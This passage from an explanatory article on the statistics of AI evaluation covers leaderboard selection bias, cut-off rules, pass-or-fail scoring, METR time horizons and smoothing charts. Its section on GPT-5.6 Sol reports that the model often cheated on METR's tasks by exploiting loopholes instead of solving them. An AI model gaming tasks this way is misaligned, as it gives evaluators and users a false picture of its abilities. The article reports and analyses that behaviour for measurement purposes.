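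Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also enters models on the leaderboard. As an experiment, they submitted the same Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The two copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

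LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It correctly pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so their scores differed by no more than one would expect from noise. The intervals were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 for each score and 15 for the difference, and the observed difference was 17. But a developer who publishes the better of two scores is exploiting this noise. With a standard error of 11, the highest score among 27 equally good variants would be a little over 20 points too high on average.

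The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' simulations show a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another, which are hard to reconcile. LMArena objects that such figures depend on the assumed spread of the variants' scores. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. For 50 equally good variants, that would imply a standard error of about 5 points, half that of the Aya-Vision scores. The number of votes may explain part of this difference, since more votes make each score more precise.

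LMArena says the bias fades as users cast new votes after a model's release. It promised to label a score "provisional" until the model has 2,000 new votes if the developer tested more than ten models in parallel. New votes do dilute the bias, but slowly if the published score also includes the old ones. A variant selected on 3,000 votes that then collects 2,000 more would still have about three-fifths of its original bias when the label comes off, whereas a score based only on the new votes would have none. Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard to publish every variant's score permanently and limit each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time. Publishing every score would at least let readers see how many variants the best one was chosen from.

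LMArena also defends private testing as a way for developers to find their best model. This defence has some merit because variants do differ in quality. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of one standard error, the same as the measurement errors. The highest measured score will then be about 2.8 standard errors above the family's average. Half of that gap is real, so the chosen variant is better than average by 1.4 standard errors, and its score is too high by another 1.4.

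Charts that show only the best score so far have the same bias, and they can't go down. If a model family's true score stays at 56 for eight releases, and each measured score has a standard error of 4, the highest measured score will be nearly 62 on average.

### Repairs that keep a single cut-off

The usual way to make a threshold rule more reliable while keeping a yes-or-no answer is to move the line by some multiple of the standard error. JCGM gives the example of a police radar with a standard error of 2%. If officers want to be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a limit of 100 km/h, they should issue tickets only from 107 km/h. ILAC, the international body for laboratory accreditation, describes a similar rule for anti-doping tests in its *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019). Laboratories set their limit at the legal threshold plus 1.645 standard errors,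 which allows a 5% chance of a false alarm for an athlete exactly on the threshold.

In the worked case, that rule requires a score of 66.6, which puts the lower end of the one-sided 95% confidence interval at 60. Under the opposite rule, a crossing counts as soon as the upper end reaches 60, which requires a score of only 53.4. The table compares these with three other rules. "Late" means the rule's condition for a crossing has not been met by release 5.

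| Rule for declaring a crossing | Early | At release 5 | Late | Median release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score of 60 or more | 47% | 26% | 26% | 5 |
| Lower confidence limit reaches 60 | 2% | 5% | 93% | 8 |
| Upper confidence limit reaches 60 | 99% | 1% | under 0.1% | 2 |
| Two scores in a row of 60 or more | 6% | 13% | 81% | 7 |
| One score of 64 or more | 10% | 14% | 76% | 7 |

The lower-limit rule nearly eliminates false alarms but typically signals the crossing three releases late. The upper-limit rule almost never misses the crossing but typically signals it three releases early, when the family is at 54. The better choice depends on how much harm each error does. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a practice closer to the upper-limit rule, in which AI developers set the pass mark some distance before the capability that worries them.

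Which way to shift a cut-off depends on which claim needs proof. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) proposes a rule for certifying that a model is safe when the AI model grading its answers makes mistakes. The rule shifts the pass mark to allow for those mistakes. In the paper's experiments, the chance of certifying an unsafe model stayed below 5% even when the grader was very unreliable. But as the grader got worse, the rule became less likely to certify safe models.

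Requiring two passes in a row cuts early declarations to 6%, because two lucky scores in a row are rare. But it means waiting for another release, and a single unlucky score after the true crossing resets the count. Testing the same release twice and requiring both scores to pass avoids the wait, but it allows 12% early declarations, and a release whose true score is exactly at the cut-off passes only a quarter of the time. Another option is to average the two scores, as a moving average does.

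Even repeated passes happen by luck if the series goes on long enough. On average, a family stuck at 56 will first pass after about six releases and first pass twice in a row after about 46. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) studies rules that require repeated passes in online experiments with no planned end, and finds that a constant requirement cannot work indefinitely, but one arbitrarily close to constant can.

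Separate lines for entering and leaving a state mainly make the verdict flip less often. Under a single cut-off, the verdict on a family that stays at exactly 60 will change at half of all releases. If the family has to reach 64 to enter the "passed" state and fall below 56 to leave it, the verdict will change at about one release in six. The higher entry line also reduces false alarms, as the last row of the table shows, but it increases misses. The lower exit line makes any false alarm last longer, because an ordinary score of 57 or 58 no longer reverses it.

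Testing only a few releases, chosen in advance, also limits false alarms. If an evaluator tests only releases 2, 5 and 8, the chance of an early declaration falls from 47% to 7%, but a family that fails at release 5 has to wait until release 8 for another test. The chance also depends on which releases are chosen. With tests at releases 1, 4 and 7, it would be 32%.

A fixed plan also lets analysts calculate how strict each look should be. McPherson found that for ten looks at accumulating data, a false-alarm rate of 1.07% per look keeps the overall rate at 5%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. *Group sequential analysis of marked point processes* describes two standard designs for medical trials. Pocock's uses the same critical value at every look, while O'Brien and Fleming's requires much stronger evidence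 to stop at the early looks.

AI evaluators often can't plan this way because they don't know how many times they will want to check. "Anytime-valid" methods allow unlimited looks but are slower to detect a real effect. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated school experiments with 100 looks at the accumulating data. When there was no effect, the ordinary 5% rule raised a false alarm in 37.6% of experiments, against about 2% for the anytime-valid methods. When there was an effect, one of the anytime-valid methods had detected it in 21% of experiments by the time each group had 200 pupils, 48% by 400 and 92% by 1,000. Both kinds of method assume that the underlying level stays the same while the data accumulate, so they suit repeated tests of one model better than a series of releases.

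A test may also be too imprecise to support a firm yes or no. ILAC describes a rule with four verdicts: pass, conditional pass, conditional fail and fail. The two conditional verdicts cover results within about two standard errors of the cut-off. In the worked case this zone runs from 52 to 68. Seven of the eight observed scores fall inside it or on its edge, so only the 47 at release 1 supports a firm verdict.

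Whichever rule people use, they need to settle it before the test. ILAC expects laboratories and customers to agree on the rule before any measurement, because a result can pass with one margin and fail with another. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) similarly recommends agreeing on thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities while the evaluation is being designed. In the worked case, the score of 62 at release 3 counts as a crossing under two of the five rules in the table, so anyone who chose a rule after seeing the score could get either verdict.

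## Cut-offs inside the measure: pass-or-fail scoring and time horizons

Many AI scores have a cut-off built into them. A programming benchmark, for instance, may run twenty checks on a piece of code and record a pass only if the code passes all of them. Code that fails one check then counts the same as an empty file. The share of tasks passed looks like a continuous measure, and people average it and fit trends to it, but the pass-or-fail scoring makes it noisier and can make steady progress look like a sudden leap.

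### What pass or fail leaves out

Suppose the quality of a model's answers varies from question to question along a bell curve with a known standard deviation, σ, and an evaluator wants to estimate the average quality. If the evaluator grades n answers on a fine scale, the variance of the average grade is σ²/n. If the evaluator records only whether each answer reaches a cut-off, the share of passes still carries information about the average, because a better model passes more often. The variance of that estimate is approximately

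σ² × p(1 − p) / (n × h²)

where p is the share of passes and h is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off. With the cut-off at the median, p is 1/2 and h is 1/√(2π), so the variance is (π/2)σ²/n. Dividing the first variance by the second gives 2/π, or about 64%. Pass-or-fail marking at the median therefore keeps 64% of the efficiency of fine grading, and an evaluator needs 157 pass-or-fail results to match 100 graded ones.

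The median is the best place for the cut-off. If the cut-off is one standard deviation from the average, efficiency falls to 44%. At two standard deviations it falls to 13%, so it takes about 760 pass-or-fail results to match 100 graded ones. The cut-off is often far from the average on new benchmarks, where nearly every answer fails, and on old ones, where nearly every answer passes.

Fine grading can be less consistent than pass-or-fail scoring. A set of automatic checks usually returns the same result each time, but two judges may disagree about how much credit a half-finished report deserves. If the grades are unreliable enough, the extra detail is of little use.

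### Twenty steps in a row

Pass-or-fail marking also changes how progress looks when a task has many steps. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others. If passing requires getting every step right, the chance of passing is that probability raised to the 20th power. The table compares this with a more lenient score, the average share of the task that the model completes before its first mistake.

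| Accuracy per step | Average progress before the first mistake | Whole task right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 1% |
| 90% | 40% | 12% |
| 95% | 61% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% |

A model family that improves from 80% to 90% per step seems to make little progress on the whole task. The next 9 points per step, from 90% to 99%, add 70 points to the task score. Someone who saw only the last column would probably conclude that the later models had gained a new ability.

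The first column can mislead too, because a rise from 90% to 99% looks modest but cuts mistakes by a factor of ten. AISI's 32-step network attack is a real task of this kind. If all its steps were equally hard and independent, accuracy per step would have to rise from 96.3% to 98.4% to produce a true rise in the completion rate from 30% to 60%. The same change can be described as a 2-point gain in accuracy per step, a halving of mistakes or a doubling of the completion rate.

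Tests with few tasks make the change look even more abrupt. A model with 80% accuracy per step completes about one 20-step task in 87. On a test of 43 such tasks, it would score zero about 61% of the time. A score of zero therefore doesn't show whether a model can never complete such tasks or only rarely does.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

These effects were central to a dispute about whether language models acquire abilities suddenly as they grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On the tasks they discussed, models performed no better than chance up to a certain size and then improved sharply. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and specialised coding among the examples of such abilities. Wei, Tay and colleagues concluded that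 nobody could predict emergent abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. If they were right, a developer could train a larger model and find that it had a dangerous ability no smaller model had shown any sign of.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps might come from the scoring. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they found on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two metrics. One gave credit only for an answer that matched the correct text exactly, and the other only for choosing the right option in a multiple-choice question. In arithmetic tests on the GPT-3 family, they replaced exact match with the number of tokens separating the answer from the correct one, and the sudden improvement became gradual, although the models and their answers were the same.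 Larger test sets also showed that small models did better than chance even under exact match. They then produced apparent jumps in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing strict enough metrics.

As in the 20-step example, an answer of several tokens is correct only if every token is right, so the probability of a correct answer stays near zero until accuracy per token is high. Cross-entropy loss, which measures how much probability a model gives to the correct text, has no such cut-off. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes it as following a smooth and predictable curve as models grow.

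Wei answered in a blog post in 2023 that exact match is often the right test. If someone asks for 15 + 23, an answer of 37 is closer than 2 but still wrong, and any amount of partial credit would be arbitrary. He and his colleagues had noticed in 2022 that the loss on some tasks improved while accuracy remained at chance, but they could not tell from this when accuracy would start to rise. A smooth measure helps with forecasting only if we know how it translates into finished tasks, and in the 20-step example we assumed that relationship.

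Later work found jumps that a change of metric does not remove. Du, Zeng and colleagues reported in 2024 that performance on certain tasks stayed at chance until a model's training loss fell below a particular level, even under continuous metrics. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. In one kind that persists, models of the same size trained from different random seeds split into a group that can do the task and a group that can't. The share that can do it rises gradually with size, so the population progresses smoothly, but any single model may still show a jump. The survey also describes abrupt changes in how models process information internally.

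Schaeffer and colleagues were therefore right that a sharp rise in exact-match scores is poor evidence of a sharp rise in the underlying ability. Their result explains many of the original examples but doesn't rule out real jumps. A developer can check whether a jump is real by scoring the same answers with a finer metric and testing several training runs.

### When only the finished job counts

For many users, all-or-nothing scoring measures what they need. A proof with one false step is invalid, and a payment of the right amount to the wrong account is still a failed payment. Someone deciding whether to leave a model to work unattended needs to know how often it finishes the job. Partial credit is more useful to someone forecasting when a later model will finish it, because partial scores rise earlier.

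In tests of dangerous abilities, the choice between pass-or-fail scoring and partial credit depends on who would use the model. A model that completes 19 steps of a 20-step attack fails if it works alone, but it may greatly help a person who can do the remaining step. A safety test that records only full completions could therefore badly understate the danger.

Evaluators can report both pass-or-fail and partial-credit scores, but the two are not directly comparable. OSWorld 2.0 tests how well models operate a computer. One published result of 20.6% counts only tasks that a model completed in full. OpenAI's result of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra includes partial credit and comes from the benchmark's offline set. Because the two results differ in scoring and tasks, the 52-point gap between them does not measure progress.

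The scoring alone could produce a gap of that size. In the 20-step example, a model that fully completed 20.6% of tasks would get 92% of its steps right and finish 48% of an average task before its first mistake. OpenAI's 72.6% lies between those two figures. OSWorld's tasks don't follow this simple pattern, but the calculation shows that one can infer little about a partial-credit score from a completion rate.

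### Milestones that need several passes

Some forecasts join several cut-offs into one event. Metaculus, a website that collects predictions, has a long-running question about when someone will publicly demonstrate a "weakly general AI". The question requires a single system that can do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver Loebner Prize, in which judges converse with the system and with people and try to tell them apart
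- score at least 90% on a difficult set of Winograd questions, which ask what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data
- learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play

The milestone is reached when the last of these requirements is met. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored at about the 89th percentile on SAT mathematics and 87.5% on WinoGrande, a set of Winograd questions. Those scores came close to meeting two of the requirements, leaving aside the limit on training data, so further progress in either field hardly affects the date. The date now depends on the tests that take longest to pass or that nobody runs. The Loebner Prize itself has not taken place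 since 2019.

A milestone of this kind also arrives later than one might expect from forecasts for its parts. Suppose each of four tests has an expected pass date of 2028, with a standard deviation of two years and independent errors. A system then has a 1 in 16 chance of passing all four by 2028, and the expected date of the last pass is 2030. The delay is shorter if the same advances bring all four tests within reach.

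*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes AI systems that speed up AI research and become far more capable than people by the end of 2027. Early in 2026, the group compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with events and estimated that progress on the measurable ones was about 65% of the predicted pace. If a benchmark score were forecast to rise from 40 to 60 in a year and reached 53, for example, it would have gained 13 of the predicted 20 points, or 65%. A pass-or-fail grade would record this as a failure, the same as if the score had stayed at 40.

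The percentage can rise or fall with each new result, which makes it more useful than a list of missed dates for updating a forecast. But it depends on which quantities go into it. In November 2026, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read its estimate of roughly a twofold speedup as several months ahead of the scenario. In the same month, Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the length of research tasks AI could complete reliably was growing far more slowly than the scenario predicted. Both can be right, because a single percentage averages over different quantities, in this case the speed of research and what an AI system can do on its own.

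### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's time horizon converts pass-or-fail results into a more familiar unit, time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Computing it requires human completion times, model results and a curve relating the two.

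METR gets the human times by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If three people need 1, 2 and 4 hours, the geometric mean is 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2 hours 20 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report that a task typically gets about four attempts, in a statistical reanalysis of the data titled *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. For 29% of the 228 tasks in the current suite, METR had no valid human measurements and used an expert's value instead.

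Next, METR gives the model six independent runs at each task, about a thousand in total, according to its regularly updated results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An automatic scorer marks each run as a success or a failure, which is the cut-off inside the measure. Staff check suspicious runs for cheating.

METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that always stays between 0 and 100%, to the results:

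log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the human time for a task, p is the model's chance of success, and p/(1 − p) is the odds of success, so an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. A higher α means a more capable model, and a higher β means that success falls faster as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of t, each doubling of task length reduces the odds by the same factor. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same kind of curve to compare models across many benchmarks.

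The last step is to find the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, METR's original suite gave a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two points determine the whole curve. β is about 0.41, so each doubling of the task length cuts the odds of success by a third. The curve gives the following chances of success.

| Human time for the task | Predicted chance of success |
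|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

The choice of success rate greatly affects a model's time horizon and can change which model is ahead. Opus 4.5's horizon is nearly 11 times as long at 50% as at 80%. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a shorter 50% horizon than Opus 4.5 but a longer 80% horizon, at 32 minutes. Extending the same curve for Opus 4.5 to 99% would give a horizon of about 7 seconds, which reflects the curve's shape more than the model's ability. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

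The horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long a person takes to do it. It is not the length of time a model can work by itself, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The person is assumed to be new to the project, like a freshly hired contractor, so someone familiar with the code might need much less time for a "two-hour" task.

On tasks as long as its 50% horizon, a model may succeed consistently on some and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR looked at its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The model succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The outcome therefore often depended on the task, and repeated runs of the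 same task added little information.

This also helps explain why the 50% and 80% horizons are so far apart. If a model had the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of human work, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, or roughly an hour and a half for Opus 4.5. The measured 80% horizon is much shorter, at 27 minutes, because some short tasks are hard for the model and some long ones are easy.

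### Long tasks and modelling choices

When the curve is shallow, small errors in success rates produce large errors in the horizon. If Opus 4.5's chance of success on a task of 4 hours 49 minutes were 60% instead of 50%, with the same slope, its 50% horizon would double to 9 hours 38 minutes. METR's 95% confidence interval for the model's horizon on the original suite ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

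Testing the best models requires long tasks, which are scarce because people must spend days completing them. In January 2026, METR announced Time Horizon 1.1, a new version of the suite that increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. It included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, although METR had measured human times for only five of these. The larger suite narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5, but its tasks were soon too short for later models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the specific number literally and noted that the model had nearly saturated the benchmark.

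Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. If a model's success rate on tasks of that length is 50%, an estimate from five independent tasks has a standard error of 22 percentage points. METR added a warning in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. A cut-off of 40 hours, for example, would depend mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

Errors in the statistical model can also affect time horizons. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a mathematical penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. According to METR's note on modelling assumptions from that month, the correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier models. The mistake had therefore made recent models look more capable and progress look somewhat faster. Repeating the tests would not have revealed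 it, since the correction left the model runs unchanged.

Nguyen and Fithian question the assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve fitted to the results of 26 AI systems. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

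The two statisticians tested their curves on groups of tasks they had left out of the fitting. Their estimates beat a version of METR's method on all 12 of their accuracy measures, with the largest gains for systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The correction makes less difference for the strongest current models, whose horizons are well above that range.

They also found that METR's published horizons closely match a simple score of each system's ability across all the tasks. So even where the horizon is doubtful as a length of time, it may still be a good indicator of general ability at software tasks. However, the strong relation between the time a task takes humans and its difficulty might not hold for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why it should, and a new set of 100-hour tasks could turn out unusually easy or hard for its length.

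### How far the horizon applies to other work

In a January 2026 METR note on the limitations of time horizons, one of the main researchers behind the original article warned that many readers overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. Treating the horizon as if it applied to all work is particularly risky, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can check.

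OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Those rates would put the 50% horizon for this kind of work at no more than about four hours in October, whereas Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours on METR's suite in February.

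Naam sees this kind of gap as evidence that charts based on METR's horizon badly overstate what AI can do in practice. The comparison is evidence against reading a 12-hour horizon as the ability to do 12 hours of a researcher's work. It is weaker evidence about the direction of progress, since success on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. Task length also predicted success poorly in OpenAI's data. The agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models, so changing the mix of tasks could change the horizon even if the agents stayed the same.

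### Three horizons for one model

When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated. Sol often tried to cheat, for instance by exploiting a loophole in a task instead of solving it. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had evaluated with the same standard harness.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon |
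|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts cheating as failure. Under that rule, Sol was roughly level with Opus 4.6. The rule makes sense for measuring how often a model does the task as instructed, but it can understate ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success can overstate ability, because the model may have cheated on tasks that were beyond it.

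Leaving those runs out removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which matter most for a strong model. R&D World reports that the resulting estimate of 71 hours had a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR (2026) published the three figures without endorsing any of them as a robust measurement of what Sol can do.

A decision rule with a 40-hour cut-off would give a "no" under the first treatment and a "yes" under the other two. More runs would not resolve this disagreement, since Sol would presumably keep cheating. An evaluator could fix the loopholes and test again, or report separate rates for solving, failing and cheating. The second option keeps information that a pass-or-fail verdict discards, and that information is also useful to anyone deciding whether to trust the model.

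METR has since published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

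These tasks cover some of the judgment that the earlier suite left out, but a score of zero useful designs has the same limitation as a score of zero on a 20-step task. A design with one serious flaw and a design with no merit both count as failures. If the researchers also graded each design for quality, they could see whether the next model had improved even if it still produced no useful designs.

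## Smoothing results over time

If results have independent errors, averaging w of them divides the standard error by √w, so an average of three scores has 58% of the error of a single score. But averaging also introduces a delay, as the worked case showed. Smoothing methods differ mainly in how much weight they give to old results.

### Three procedures

A moving average gives the latest w results equal weight:

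average_i = (x_i + x_(i−1) + … + x_(i−w+1)) / w

The change in the average depends as much on the score that drops out as on the one that is added. In the worked case, the observed score jumped from 57 to 66 between releases 5 and 6. The three-release average rose by only 1.3 points, from (62 + 54 + 57)/3 = 57.7 to (54 + 57 + 66)/3 = 59.0, because the 62 from release 3 dropped out.

An exponentially weighted average lets old results fade gradually:

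z_i = λx_i + (1 − λ)z_(i−1)

Here z_(i−1) is the previous average and λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of the newest result. For the starting value, course notes from Montana State University suggest a target value if there is one, or else the average of some preliminary data. If we instead start from the first score, 52, and set λ to 0.5, release 1 gives 0.5 × 47 + 0.5 × 52 = 49.5. Release 2 gives 0.5 × 55 + 0.5 × 49.5 = 52.3, and release 3 gives 57.1. The averages for releases 4 to 7 are 55.6, 56.3, 61.1 and 62.1, so the average first reaches 60 at release 6, one release before the three-release moving average does.

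That difference is due to luck in this run. The SAS software manual page *EWMACHART Statement* gives λ = 2/(w + 1) as the weight that makes the two kinds of chart equivalent in the long run, which is 0.5 for w = 3. Both averages then have a standard error of 2.3 points in the worked case and use data that are on average one release old. The exponential version did better because it gave half its weight to the lucky 66 at release 6.

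The third procedure is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge, published in 1954. Its formula is

C_i = max(0, C_(i−1) + d_i − k)

The deviation d_i is the latest result minus its expected value, measured in standard errors. Subtracting the allowance k at each step keeps ordinary noise from building up in the sum. Because the sum can't fall below zero, a long run of poor results can't offset a later improvement. The alarm sounds when the sum reaches a limit, h. A second sum with the signs reversed can detect declines.

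Suppose an online model has always scored about 50 on a test, with a standard error of 4, and its weekly scores are now 48, 56, 54, 58, 52, 56 and 57. Each week, a running sum adds the number of standard errors by which the score exceeds 50, minus an allowance of 0.5, and resets to zero if it would turn negative. The first score leaves the sum at zero. The second is 1.5 standard errors above 50, so it adds 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0. The next five scores bring the sum to 1.5, 3.0, 3.0, 4.0 and 5.25, so it passes a limit of 5 at the seventh test. No single score is remarkable, and a rule that flagged only scores at least three standard errors above 50 would require a 62.

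The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* recommends setting the allowance to half the size of the change one wants to catch. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, this choice gives the shortest average wait to detect such a change among all charts with the same average time between false alarms. The common default of 0.5 therefore suits a change of one standard deviation.

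### How long until the alarm

Engineers compare these procedures by average run length, the expected number of observations before an alarm. It should be long while nothing has changed and short after a real change. Shewhart's single-point chart usually signals an alarm when a result falls more than three standard deviations from the expected value. With normal errors and no change, each result has a 0.27% chance of triggering an alarm, so the average run length is 1/0.0027, or about 370. If the true value rises by one standard deviation, the upper limit is only two standard deviations away. The chance of an alarm per result rises to 2.28%, so the average run length falls to 44.

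The cumulative sum has no equally simple formula, because each sum depends on the one before. A standard approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives the run length for changes in one direction as

(e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

where Δ is the shift minus the allowance and b is the limit plus 1.166. With an allowance of 0.5, a limit of 5 and no shift, this comes to 938. A chart that watches both directions has half that run length, 469. After a shift of one standard deviation the formula gives 10.3. These values are close to the 465 and 10.4 that the software company JMP calculates in JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*. The table uses JMP's figures for the cumulative sum and the normal distribution for the single-point limit.

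| Shift, in standard deviations | Single-point limit | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 1.5 | 15.0 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The cumulative sum detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the single-point limit, while giving fewer false alarms. This speed advantage disappears when the shift reaches about 2.5 standard deviations. After a shift of four standard deviations, the first new result usually crosses the single-point limit, whereas the sum grows by only about 3.5 per observation and typically needs two observations to reach its threshold of 5.

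Individual runs vary widely around these averages. When nothing has changed, the single-point limit gives its first false alarm within 257 observations in half of all runs, and within 39 in about one run in ten.

### The lag on a rising series

Run lengths describe a value that stays constant and then jumps. On a steadily rising series, a moving average of the last w results lags by (w − 1)/2 periods, the average age of results that are 0 to w − 1 periods old. The moving average is therefore too low by this lag times the slope.

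If an index gains 15 points a year and is released quarterly, it gains 3.75 points per release, and its latest four releases might be 100, 103.75, 107.5 and 111.25. Their average is 105.6, which is 5.6 points below the newest. The formula gives the same lag, 1.5 quarters × 3.75 points per quarter. If progress is steady, the lag doesn't distort its rate, because the average also gains 15 points a year.

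Averaging more releases reduces random error slowly but increases the lag quickly. In the worked case, an average of three releases has a standard error of 2.3 points and lags by 2 points, so its typical total error is about 3.1. An average of five has a standard error of 1.8 but lags by 4 points, which raises the total error to 4.4. It is therefore a worse guide to the current level than the newest score alone, which has an error of 4.

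Irregular releases make the lag irregular. Suppose a developer releases models in January, September and October. In October the three results are nine months, one month and zero months old, an average of 3.3 months. If the releases had come in January, February and October, the average age would be 5.7 months. If scores rise 15 points a year, the average score would be 4.2 points too low in the first case and 7.1 points too low in the second. A reader could mistake this difference for a change in progress.

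### The worked case with a three-release average

If the reader in the worked case waits for the average of the latest three scores to reach 60, instead of a single score, the chance of an early announcement falls from 47% to about 4%. At release 4, the last one before the true crossing, the average has an expected value of 56 and a standard error of 2.3, so a false alarm requires an average 1.7 standard errors above its expected value. The median announcement comes one release later, at release 6 instead of release 5.

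Part of this improvement comes from the average's lag rather than from smoothing. The average lags by one release, or 2 points, so a cut-off of 60 on the average works like a cut-off of 62 on the current level. A fair comparison has to use a cut-off of 62 for the single-score rule.

| Rule for declaring a crossing | Early | At release 5 | Late | Median release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of latest three is 60 or more | 4% | 16% | 80% | 6 |
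| One score of 62 or more | 24% | 23% | 53% | 6 |
| One score of 65.4 or more | 4% | 8% | 87% | 7 |
| Average of latest three is 58 or more | 20% | 32% | 47% | 5 |

Raising the single-score cut-off to 62 halves the false-alarm rate to 24%, which is still more than five times the rate with the average. However, an on-time declaration of the crossing is more likely with this rule than with the average. Reducing the single-score false-alarm rate to 4% takes a cut-off of about 65.4. The median declaration then comes at release 7, about one release later than with averaging at the same false-alarm rate.

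Lowering the cut-off on the average to 58, as in the last row, removes the lag. The median declaration is then on time, as it is with a cut-off of 60 on a single score, but the chance of an early declaration is 20% instead of 47%. Choosing 58 requires knowing that the family gains 2 points per release. If the gain were smaller, the lag would also be smaller, and a cut-off of 58 would be too low.

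Averaging helps less when the releases are scored on the same test, because they then share part of their error. If they share all of it, a cut-off of 60 on the average is the same rule as a cut-off of 62 on the newest score, and both have a 16% chance of an early alarm. Smoothing then helps only by effectively raising the cut-off.

### Why AI releases do not fit the textbook

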